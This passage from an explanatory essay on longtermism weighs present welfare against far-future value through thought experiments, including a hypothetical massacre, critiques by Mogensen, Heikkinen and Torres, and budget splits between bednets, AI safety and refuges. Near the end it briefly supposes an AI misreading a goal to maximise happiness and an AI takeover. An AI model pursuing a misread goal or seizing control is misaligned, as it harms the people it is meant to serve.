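| Scheffler's attachments | Yes, where others value them | Yes, while people care about it | Yes, where people value them |
| Frick's value of the species | Only those needed for its survival | Yes | Only those needed for its survival |
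| Unfinished business | Only as contributors | Yes, while it has work to finish | Those that continue the work, such as libraries |

Institutions and cultures are easy to overlook because people can often be happy without them. In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) discusses how climate change is causing reindeer herding to decline among the Sami people of Lapland. Future generations may be content with completely different ways of life, so if only welfare counts, there may be little to regret once the herders' own losses are over. Westeren argues that some things have irreplaceable value and that climate policy should give priority to preserving them.

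It can be hard to tell which things are irreplaceable. The poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned some poplars felled beside the Thames near Oxford. They have since been replanted twice, and Westeren describes the present trees as majestic. Replanting restored the view for anyone who valued it, but it couldn't bring back the particular trees that someone might have loved. Westeren also gives the example of Skara Brae, a Neolithic settlement in Orkney threatened by rising seas and stronger storms. Nobody has lived there for thousands of years, and we can't build another.

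A culture can change and still be preserved. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it was, but Pugh and colleagues point out that it had already acquired plumbing and electricity without losing its identity. Nebel imagines a more drastic change in which the college becomes a Christian rock record label. Anyone who wants to preserve present civilisation has to judge which changes would leave its identity intact and which, like Nebel's example, would be too drastic. Since Cohen gave justice priority, he would not have protected an unjust institution just because it was old.

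These differences affect what is worth funding. A bunker with 10,000 people and a copy of every scientific paper could preserve the species and much of its unfinished business, but it would do nothing for nearly everyone alive, and most languages and institutions would disappear. A vaccine stockpile might protect all of these from a pandemic. If the two projects reduced the risk of extinction equally, concern for the species and its unfinished business would give little reason to prefer the vaccines, while Cohen's and Scheffler's arguments would give a strong one.

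## Whether the present may be harmed for the sake of the future

People can have good reasons to preserve present civilisation and still wonder what they may do to it when more is at stake in the far future. Someone acting for that future might fail to help living people, expose them to a risk, or deliberately harm them. To compare these, suppose each of the following acts reduces the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100 million and results in 250 deaths.

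- **The donation:** a donor gives $1 million to AI safety instead of buying bednets, which would have saved 250 people from malaria.
- **The vaccination:** a government makes a million people take a vaccine against an engineered disease that might otherwise break out in some later decade. Each of them has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying from side effects, so about 250 die.
- **The massacre:** a government kills 250 villagers in a neighbouring country to frighten its rulers into giving up biological weapons.

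On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, each act saves a million future lives in expectation, so someone who looks only at total welfare should rate all three about equally. But most people would call the donation permissible, have doubts about the vaccination, and find the massacre monstrous.

### From what is best to what one ought to do

Deontic strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, they ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. This doesn't follow from the axiological thesis alone, because a side constraint might forbid the best option, or a prerogative might permit people to favour their own lives and families over the greater good.

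Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and any personal prerogatives are minor by comparison, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

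If near-best options are also the ones that are near-best for the far future, as the axiological thesis holds, the deontic thesis follows.

Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with familiar cases. Kant held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he gave the stakes too little weight. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives. The premise still leaves room for absolute rules, perhaps that nobody may ever torture or that a parent may always save her own child.

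To support the second premise, they point out that choosing between charities or careers rarely violates anyone's rights, and that the sacrifices involved are usually modest for people in rich countries. How much to give in total is a harder question, but they argue that even if there is a limit to what people are morally required to sacrifice, rich societies are far below it.

Wilkinson emphasises in *How to neglect the long term* that even this deontic thesis requires people to do what is best for the far future only when no serious side constraints apply. The donation meets that condition, the massacre plainly doesn't, and the vaccination is less clear. Governments routinely impose small risks on people, but a compulsory 1 in 4,000 chance of death, mostly for the benefit of others, looks serious. Where a serious constraint applies, the argument has no conclusion, so it neither permits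 nor forbids the massacre.

The benefit ratio has its own restriction, which excludes options that do net harm in the near future. Compared with wasting the money, the donation does no harm, so failing to prevent the 250 malaria deaths counts only as forgoing a benefit. The vaccination and the massacre each kill 250 people and save about 83 living people in expectation (8.3 billion divided by 100 million), so both do net harm and are excluded.

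However, the restriction depends on the net harm to living people, not on whether anyone is killed. If the massacre cut extinction risk by 1 in 30 million, it would save about 277 living people in expectation, so there would be no net harm and only a side constraint could rule it out.

### Two reasons against atrocities

Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their argument could justify atrocities, such as the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to create a more liberal and democratic world. They think not, for two reasons. First, when a constraint is this serious, it is much more plausible that it is absolute or nearly so, or at least that a high expected value isn't enough to override it. Second, they think that in almost all cases some other option would do a similar amount of long-term good without violating the constraint, just as France could have become a liberal democracy without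 the Terror.

The claim about harmless alternatives is plausible for the massacre. The government could offer its neighbour a treaty, and killing villagers might well lead the neighbour to build more weapons. But the claim has three weaknesses.

An alternative replaces a harmful act only if the act would add nothing once the alternative was taken. Suppose a government could reduce extinction risk by carrying out a massacre that would end a weapons programme. If a treaty would end the programme, the massacre would add nothing. A donation to AI safety might reduce the risk by just as much, but the government could make the donation and carry out the massacre too, and so get both reductions. The alternative must therefore provide the same benefit as the harmful act, not just an equally large one.

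Two options that do "a similar amount" of good can also differ by many lives. If the treaty would do 99% as much as the massacre to reduce the risk, the missing 1% would be worth 10,000 lives on the restricted estimate and 100 trillion on the main one. Both numbers exceed the 250 villagers who would be killed, so someone who simply adds up lives would still choose the massacre.

Finding an alternative to harming people now takes time. A government that has years to prevent a war can usually find a peaceful way to do it, but one that has an hour to stop an outbreak may not. People are also most likely to misjudge the danger in an emergency, which is a reason for caution but doesn't give the government another option.

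The case against the massacre therefore rests mostly on the constraint against killing. A constraint that gives way above some threshold may not be enough to forbid it. If a government may kill one person to save 1,000, then it may kill 250 to save 250,000, and the massacre has an expected benefit of a million lives. To forbid it, the constraint must be close to absolute or disregard benefits as speculative as a 1 in 100 million chance.

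### When high stakes do not create a duty

Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, grants that far-future effects may matter most to how good our options are, but doubts that we can infer from this what we ought to do. He rejects what he calls the Stakes Principle, which holds that when enough value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant by comparison, so we ought to do whatever is best.

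His first counterexample is a well-known case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue Jones however many viewers this would annoy. But the viewers' enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers, finishing the broadcast would do more good than rescuing him.

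We could instead deny that any number of viewers would make it better to leave Jones there. Mogensen replies that it is better to spare many people a pain than to spare one person a slightly worse one. If we repeat this step with milder pains and larger numbers, we eventually reach the annoyance of missing a match. So if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than sparing Jones his pain.

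The same chain doesn't show that we ought to leave Jones where he is, because "ought to do this rather than that" doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. Mogensen gives an example with a runaway train:

- We ought to divert the train so that it kills one person, rather than let it kill five.
- We ought to let it kill the five, rather than push someone in front of it and leave her with a life barely worth living.
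- But it isn't true that we ought to divert the train and kill a person, rather than push that same person and leave her alive with those injuries. Being pushed would be better for her and worse for nobody.

The case of Jones is also a problem for the first premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument. Leaving him there would be best if the audience were large enough, and it would violate no side constraint of the usual kind, yet it seems wrong.

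Mogensen thinks the non-identity problem, Parfit's point that our choices change who is born, is a greater obstacle. People in an improved future would not otherwise have existed, so they are not better off than they would have been without the improvement.

Mogensen illustrates this with Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare and agrees that it would be better to wait, but he questions whether Hiroko is obliged to. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were the sighted one. It would be surprising if she were obliged to have the sighted child rather than the blind one.

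Someone might explain this by saying that it would be too much to ask Hiroko to remain childless, while waiting a year is a small sacrifice. Mogensen replies that our judgements about the first two choices stay the same even if we imagine that she would be equally content in every case. It is also not enough to say that waiting has the better outcome, because having a happy child may also be better than having none, and nobody is obliged to have one.

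This case involves only one child, but Mogensen adds that if Hiroko may conceive now, she may presumably make the same choice whenever she faces it again. With enough repetitions, the lost value becomes as large as we like, and she still does nothing wrong. This step is doubtful, because a person may be free to refuse any one appeal for help without being free to refuse every appeal for her whole life.

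Mogensen also suspects that people think Hiroko must wait because blindness falls below what they regard as normal. Few would say that she must wait a year to have a child with unusually sharp senses. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their lives may be more like giving them sharper senses than preventing blindness.

To explain how an option could be much better without being obligatory, Mogensen borrows a distinction between a reason's power to justify an act and its power to require it. Someone may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to herself. She may also stay at home and play video games instead of taking that risk, but she may not break the lunch date to play them. The chance to save the stranger can therefore justify breaking the promise, but it can't require her to give up her games. Perhaps the value of creating happy people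 can likewise justify an act without requiring it. Preventing miserable lives could be different, and Mogensen considers a version of the view on which we can have a duty not to create them.

If this is right, the donor does something good but has no duty to do it for the sake of happy future people. She might still have a duty to prevent a future full of misery, or to protect people now alive. But the view gives the villagers less protection. In Mogensen's view, a reason's power to justify is proportional to how good the new lives would be, so a vast future could justify a great deal unless a separate constraint forbids killing.

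Greaves and MacAskill object that this approach would excuse too much. Nearly all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If that cancelled our duties to them, governments would have hardly any duty to protect the welfare of later generations from climate change. A defender of Mogensen's view could point to the harm to people already alive and to lives so bad that nobody should have to live them, but these account for only part of the damage.

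### Small benefits to very many people

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, considers cases like Jones's a deeper threat to longtermism than Mogensen does. On fully aggregative views, enough small harms always outweigh one large harm, while on non-aggregative views they never do. On partially aggregative views, ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of headaches can. Heikkinen calls the non-aggregative and partially aggregative views "anti-aggregative".

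Heikkinen imagines Lisa has $1 million, which she must spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Anti-aggregative views favour saving the life. He thinks a strong longtermist would choose the foundation, because strong longtermists count all effects equally and add them up across the whole future. He accepts that Greaves and MacAskill's later paper, which is mainly about money that could support any cause, may not cover Lisa's decision.

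That restriction wouldn't exclude Sarah, who can spend $1 million on anything. If she gives it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to extremely poor families in Uganda, about a thousand households will certainly benefit. If she gives it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, she has a tiny chance of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people.

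To decide Sarah's case, an anti-aggregationist must decide whether to judge people's claims by how things turn out or by their chances beforehand. Heikkinen adapts an example from Johann Frick in which a million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails to protect 10,000 of them, and nobody can tell which. Vaccine B works for everyone but kills 10,000 children with a known gene. The number of deaths is the same, but A seems clearly better, because it gives each child only a 1% risk of dying, whereas B means certain death for some. This suggests we should judge claims by chances beforehand. On that view, a guaranteed benefit gives someone a stronger claim than a tiny chance of a similar benefit, so Sarah should choose GiveDirectly.

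By the same standard, the villagers have an overwhelming complaint against the massacre, because they face certain death to raise everyone else's chance of survival by 1 in 100 million. The vaccinated people face a risk 25,000 times as large as that increase. If doctors could identify the 250 who would die, those people would have almost as strong a complaint as the villagers.

The people the donor fails to help have a weaker complaint because nobody knows whom the bednets would save. If $1 million protected 250,000 children, each child's risk of dying would fall by 1 in 1,000. That is still a much bigger benefit than a 1 in 100 million improvement, so anti-aggregative views seem to favour bednets.

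Heikkinen thinks the conflict extends to preventing extinction in general. Even if coming into existence benefits a person, it is plausibly a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. Humanity's survival would then resemble Lisa's foundation in providing moderate benefits to a huge number of people.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with cases in which small benefits do seem to create duties. A Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War, a citizen's decision to vote, and a person's decision to cut her carbon emissions each make very little difference to any other individual. In at least some of these cases, the person is clearly obliged to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the total value at stake best explains why.

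Heikkinen answers that partially aggregative views do count small benefits, unless a much stronger claim competes with them. On such a view, a citizen may have a duty to vote, but not if she would have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede part of this in a note. None of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, so the examples may differ from a choice between the near and far future.

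The anti-aggregative case also has a limit, because if one identified person's claim always took priority, a government would have to treat a single patient rather than vaccinate billions of people who each had a small risk of dying. Mogensen thinks nobody should take such a view seriously. Heikkinen also rejects it, and therefore stipulates that the expected value of the AI research is higher than that of GiveDirectly, but not overwhelmingly so. This is a large concession, because longtermists usually claim that the difference is overwhelming. Even on the restricted estimate, the donation saves 4,000 times as many lives as bednets would.

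Longtermists could try to accommodate anti-aggregative views by focusing on futures that contain extreme suffering, since people in them would have claims as strong as anyone's today. But each of those people would have only a tiny chance of benefiting from what we do now. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against these views.

### The charge that longtermism could excuse atrocities

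Torres objects both to a duty to fund one cause over another and to the harms that longtermism might excuse or require. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres's essay in Current Affairs, begins with a remark by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn that climate change won't be an existential risk unless warming runs out of control. Torres argues there that longtermists trivialise past atrocities such as the Holocaust and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimise future ones. A short book by Torres from the same year goes further, arguing that longtermists would have to be willing to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons if this would prevent extinction.

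Germany has about 84 million people. Someone who counted only people now alive would accept their deaths to cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. A total utilitarian would accept them for a cut of about 1 in 1.2 million on the restricted estimate, or 1 in 12 quadrillion on the main estimate. These figures leave out the other effects of such an attack, including further wars.

It is easy to confuse what a moral theory implies with what its defenders endorse or what a misguided follower might do.

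| Act | Total utilitarianism | Deontic strong longtermism | Its defenders | A misguided follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Required, unless something better is available | Required | Endorse it | Might stop caring about malaria |
| Vaccination | Required, unless something better is available | Depends on how serious the constraint is | No single answer | Might impose the risk on the basis of a guess |
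| Massacre | Required, unless something better is available | Outside its scope | Reject it | Might kill for a benefit that nobody can check |

Torres's charge is accurate about total utilitarianism if no better option is available, but Greaves and MacAskill designed the deontic thesis not to rely on that theory. Greaves and colleagues also base the duty to help the far future partly on how little people have to sacrifice to do so. That is a reason for people to make modest sacrifices themselves, but it does not justify imposing large ones on others.

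Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, makes a similar defence, arguing that the objection about mass murder applies to every form of consequentialism, that longtermism doesn't have to rest on utilitarianism, and that longtermists put a high priority on peace and disarmament. This is fair, but it understates how much the size of the future matters. Any utilitarian might kill one person to save five, but one who counts 10²⁴ future lives might kill millions for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

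Torres also argues that longtermism supports mass surveillance, a policy Bostrom has explored as a way to stop individuals from misusing dangerous technology. Belfield replies that the main threats come from states and large companies, so watching everyone would bring too little benefit to justify the downsides. This argument could weaken if it became easy for one person to engineer a deadly disease.

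### Firm rules and moral uncertainty

Many longtermists defend a firm rule against causing serious harm, even for a good cause. People who think they have found an exception are often wrong, and violence tends to destroy the trust and cooperation needed to reduce the risk of extinction.

If the only reason for the rule is that people make mistakes, large enough stakes can outweigh it. Suppose the massacre had the same odds as the AI safety programme considered earlier, a 51% chance of reducing the risk and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected gain would be 20,000 lives, still 80 times the number killed. On this reasoning, the rule is justified only if massacres do more harm than good on average. That is probably true, given how often violence provokes more violence, but a side constraint would protect the villagers even if it were false.

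Another common reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Few longtermists are certain that any one moral theory is true, and they tend to avoid acts that are seriously wrong according to some plausible theories. How much protection this gives depends on how they combine the theories. Suppose a government gives total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being true, gives the other 90% to a theory that forbids killing, and weights each theory's verdict by its probability. The massacre then gets about 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 points in its favour. To outweigh this, each killing has to be about 440 times as bad under the other theory as a death is under utilitarianism. On the main estimate, it has to be over 4 trillion times as bad.

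The villagers would be safer if the government used Bostrom's moral parliament. Delegates who think killing is forbidden would give up a lot to prevent the massacre, while utilitarian delegates could accept a ban in return for more money for pandemic prevention. The ban would hold no matter how many future lives the utilitarians expected, because their number of votes would depend on how probable their theory was, not on how much they thought was at stake.

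None of these replies can stop a ruler who uses future generations as a pretext. Rulers have used religion, national security and equality in the same way, so the problem isn't unique to longtermism. But a claim to have reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million is unusually hard to disprove. Anyone trying to restrain such a ruler would do better to insist that killing the villagers is forbidden than to argue about the estimate.

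## Dividing effort between present welfare and the far future

Most people who want to help the far future have money or working hours to divide, and never face a choice like the massacre. Some of the projects they could choose would help living people too.

### What living people gain

Under the 2021 assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. In expectation, that saves 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each. This is about three times the $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets.

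A programme that cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million living people. Saving that many with bednets would cost $32 billion, so any programme that achieved the cut for less would be more cost-effective than bednets, even counting only people alive today. On the 2021 assumptions, the cut would cost $100 billion. If the risk from AI is 10% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still reduces it by a hundredth, the cut would cost $1 billion.

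Governments of rich countries already spend far more than $4,000 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should therefore do much more to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade.

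They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
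2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the programme costs. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. Assuming that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

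The least certain figure is the size of the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours, though nobody has measured this. Nearly $300 billion of the money would go on pandemic measures, but Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics implies a risk of only about 0.3% per decade. To achieve the whole reduction alone, these measures would have to remove about a third of that risk.

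However, there is a separate case for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

It is easier for a programme to pass a government's cost-benefit test than to be more cost-effective than bednets. The whole programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is cheap by the standards of American regulation. If we count everyone in the world, it saves five million people at $80,000 each, which is 20 times what it would cost to save them with bednets. An American official and an international donor could therefore disagree about whether to fund it, even if both cared only about people alive today.

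Concern for living people can also justify very large sacrifices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI and guarantee people indefinite prosperity. The planner would give up at least 70% of consumption in every period to do so. The figure is so high because people who expect endless abundance have a great deal to lose.

### What longtermism adds

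Shulman and Thornley think a government would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens if it treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. It might pay researchers to leave fields that pose only tiny risks, or cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies. Voters would not keep such a government in office.

One proposal is for longtermists to accept cost-benefit analysis as the standard for public spending, and to persuade citizens to pay more out of concern for later generations. American agencies already count some of what people would pay to benefit others. For example, the Department of Justice has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year to the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

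Shulman and Thornley expect this compromise to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, because the best measures would already pass the cost-benefit test and further measures would achieve less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

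A total utilitarian might still want the extra measures. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, even a further 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk is worth ten billion lives. The political argument against them is stronger. If voters fear that longtermists will sacrifice them for later generations, they may keep longtermists out of government altogether, which would block even the programmes that both sides want.

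### Where the two aims part

A refuge is a shelter where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Suppose $100 million pays for one that houses 1,000 people and reduces the risk of extinction by 3 in a million. In expectation, it saves almost nobody now alive, but it saves 300 million future lives on the restricted estimate. These figures are illustrative, but any refuge will protect only a tiny share of people now alive.

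Very long-lived funds do even less for people alive today, who would all die before the trustees spent anything. But Greaves and Tarsney think investing money for philanthropists centuries from now could do more good than spending it today, especially since most donors are impatient and save too little. At a real return of 3% a year, $1 million grows to about $369 million in 200 years. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone seizes or squanders the fund, the expected amount is about $49 million. Even if helping people cost ten times as much by then, the fund would do nearly five times as much good as spending the money now. However, future trustees might have poor judgement.

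The aims can also diverge when a project mainly helps people alive today. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war therefore does more to protect living people than to reduce existential risk, although a war could also leave survivors less able to cope with other dangers.

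### How soon the good opportunities run out

Helping people today would conflict only mildly with improving the far future if a few cheap measures achieved most of what is possible for the far future. This fits minimal longtermism, the narrower of the two versions of longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney distinguish. Minimal longtermism might justify spending less than 2% of world output on the risks from new technology, after which extra money would do more good for people today. Under expansive longtermism, the broader version, there are many ways to improve the far future, and they would remain the best use of extra money even if the world already spent more than half its output on them.

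A simple model shows how much depends on the present value of risk reduction. In the model, doubling spending on risk reduction halves the good that an extra dollar spent on it does, and doubling a person's consumption halves the good that an extra dollar does for them. The world spends about 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk.

Suppose an extra dollar spent on reducing risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year. The two uses would do equal good if the world spent ten times as much on reducing risk, which would be 0.01% of output. Giving everyone $500 a year would take about 4% of output. The best ratio of consumption to risk reduction is therefore 4 to 0.01, or 400 to 1. At that ratio, about 0.25% of output goes to reducing risk. Greaves and Tarsney work out the first and last rows of this table, and the same method gives the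 other two.

| Good done by an extra dollar for risk reduction, compared with giving it to the very poor | Best share of world output for risk reduction |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

Longtermists disagree about which row is closest to the truth. One commenter on David Manheim's post *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* recalled a survey of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. By the commenter's account, most were unwilling to say that one of the movement's funds did even 100 times as much good as another. A difference of that size would point to a few per cent of world output, but the model's assumption about diminishing returns is uncertain.

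Devoting a large share of effort to the far future need not make people today miserable. Greaves and Tarsney describe two possible worlds. In the first, a bleak one, most people work on preventing extinction, live on rice and beans, and have hardly any medical care or entertainment. In the second, the best projects aimed directly at preventing extinction soon run out, and the next best way to reduce risk is to have good government, education and prosperity. They find the first world somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. The second would look much like what people concerned only with the present already want.

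Expansive longtermism could also apply to everyday decisions. A nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive, which slightly affects economic growth and so perhaps the far future. Greaves and Tarsney consider this kind of argument suggestive but inconclusive. The effect on the far future might be so weak that the person's enjoyment of the breakfast matters more.

### Sharing out space

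Dividing space seems much easier than dividing money. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe in any way physics allows. Some people would want it to turn everything into whatever is most valuable, perhaps minds far happier than ours, even if that meant replacing everyone on Earth. Others would want to preserve humans and other existing life. Baum and Owe suggest keeping Earth and its surroundings for existing life and using the rest of the reachable universe to create as much value as possible.

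Neither side would give up much. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and is one of at least 100 billion galaxies. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's earlier figure, it could provide only about one part in 20 billion of the value a civilisation could create, so the other side would lose almost nothing even if the whole galaxy were kept for existing life.

Baum and Owe note that Bostrom proposed a similar division in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered using AI to turn nearly all the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while preserving the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth.

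In a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the Solar System and a large share of other resources, while morally reflective AIs decide how to use the rest. Distant galaxies take so long to reach that people who care little about the remote future should hardly miss them. But some people would object to certain uses, such as filling the galaxies with lives barely worth living.

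A division could also protect Earth from mistakes. An AI told to maximise happiness might instead fill space with smiley faces, but if it left Earth alone, something valuable would remain. Baum and Owe admit that a different failure could breach the boundary, and Earth might then be lost as well.

The division takes effect only after the technology to settle space exists, and living people face the risks of building it before then. If launching a powerful AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a promise that humans can keep the Solar System doesn't reduce that chance. The promise also leaves open when to launch, since people who consider only the welfare of the living may accept more risk to get cures sooner.

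A tiny share of the universe's galaxies would be enough to satisfy concern for living people, but this doesn't help with dividing today's budgets, because a similarly small share of this year's money would buy very few bednets.

### Three rules for $100 million

A hypothetical donor has $100 million to divide between bednets, AI safety and the refuge described above. The table shows the results of putting all the money into each option if the risk from AI is 0.25% and the other assumptions from 2021 are unchanged. It uses the restricted estimate for future lives and leaves out any long-run effects of bednets.

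| Use of $100 million | Living people saved | Future lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 25,000 | None |
| AI safety | 20,000 | 250 million |
| Refuge | Practically none | 300 million |

A donor who maximises expected value on the total view would put all her money into the refuge, because the extra 50 million future lives far outnumber the 20,000 living people whom AI safety would save. A donor with a very large budget might still divide it, because each extra refuge would do less good than the last.

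**Splitting the budget among moral views** gives each view a share proportional to the donor's credence in it. For example, a donor could use the shares in a moral parliament that Bentham's Bulldog imagines, with 50% for the total view, 30% for a person-affecting view and 20% for a critical-level view. The total view's $50 million goes to the refuge. If the person-affecting view counts only people now alive, its $30 million goes to bednets. Adding more people may not be good on the critical-level view, but its $20 million could go to AI safety to prevent a takeover that would make later lives worse.

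**Weaker longtermism**, which Manheim proposes in *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, gives the near term and the far future roughly equal weight. He clarifies in the comments that the far future as a whole should count for no more than half of all value, not that each future life should count half as much as a present one. Bednets would save about 3.1 millionths of the people now alive, the refuge would preserve 3 millionths of the far future, and AI safety would preserve 2.5 millionths of both. With the near term and the far future each weighted at 0.5, bednets score about 1.6, the refuge 1.5 and AI safety 2.5, so all the money goes to AI safety.

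The next table shows how the shares, in millions of dollars, change with the risk from AI.

| Risk from AI | Maximise expected value | Split among moral views | Weaker longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Refuge 100 | Refuge 50, bednets 30, AI safety 20 | Bednets 100 |
| 0.25% | Refuge 100 | Refuge 50, bednets 30, AI safety 20 | AI safety 100 |
| 1% or more | AI safety 100 | AI safety 100 | AI safety 100 |

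If the risk is at least 1%, spending on AI safety saves more living people than bednets and more future lives than the refuge, so the choice of rule makes no difference. Most researchers estimate a risk in that range, though the assumption about what $1 billion achieves is still a guess.

At a risk of 0.25%, splitting the budget saves 11,500 living people and 200 million future lives, but spending everything on AI safety would save more of both. A commenter on Manheim's post recalled a talk in which Ord said that splitting money evenly between the best near-term project and the best long-term project can do less good than spending it all on a third project that is fairly good at both. If the supporters of each view could bargain, they would pool their money to fund the third project.

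Splitting still has an advantage when estimates are unreliable. If the refuge reduced the risk by 2 in a million instead of 3, someone maximising expected value would move the entire $100 million to AI safety. With a split budget, only the total view's $50 million would move.

Weaker longtermism keeps larger estimates of the future from outweighing the present, but it does so by making each future person count for less as the number of future people grows. If the present and the future get equal weight, each living person counts about 12,500 times as much as each future person, even on the restricted estimate. This is the same bonus for living people that seemed too large earlier. It is hard to see why a future person should matter less because astronomers have found more galaxies where other people could live.

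Manheim only tentatively suggests weighting the present and the far future equally. He thinks almost any substantial weight on the far future would lead people to do much more about existential risk than they do now, while still letting them take losses to the present into account. One commenter doubted that any utilitarian argument could give the present about half the weight. The commenter thought it more honest to admit that part of a person cares about galaxies and part about ice cream, and to let both have some influence. Manheim agreed that this had led him to his conclusion.

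Few longtermists would apply the first rule to everything. According to another commenter, even the most committed effective altruists typically want about 20% of the movement's resources to go to near-term causes. The commenter also mentions Ord's rough target of spending 0.1% of world output on reducing existential risk, which would be about $100 billion a year, a hundred times what Greaves and Tarsney assume the world spends now.
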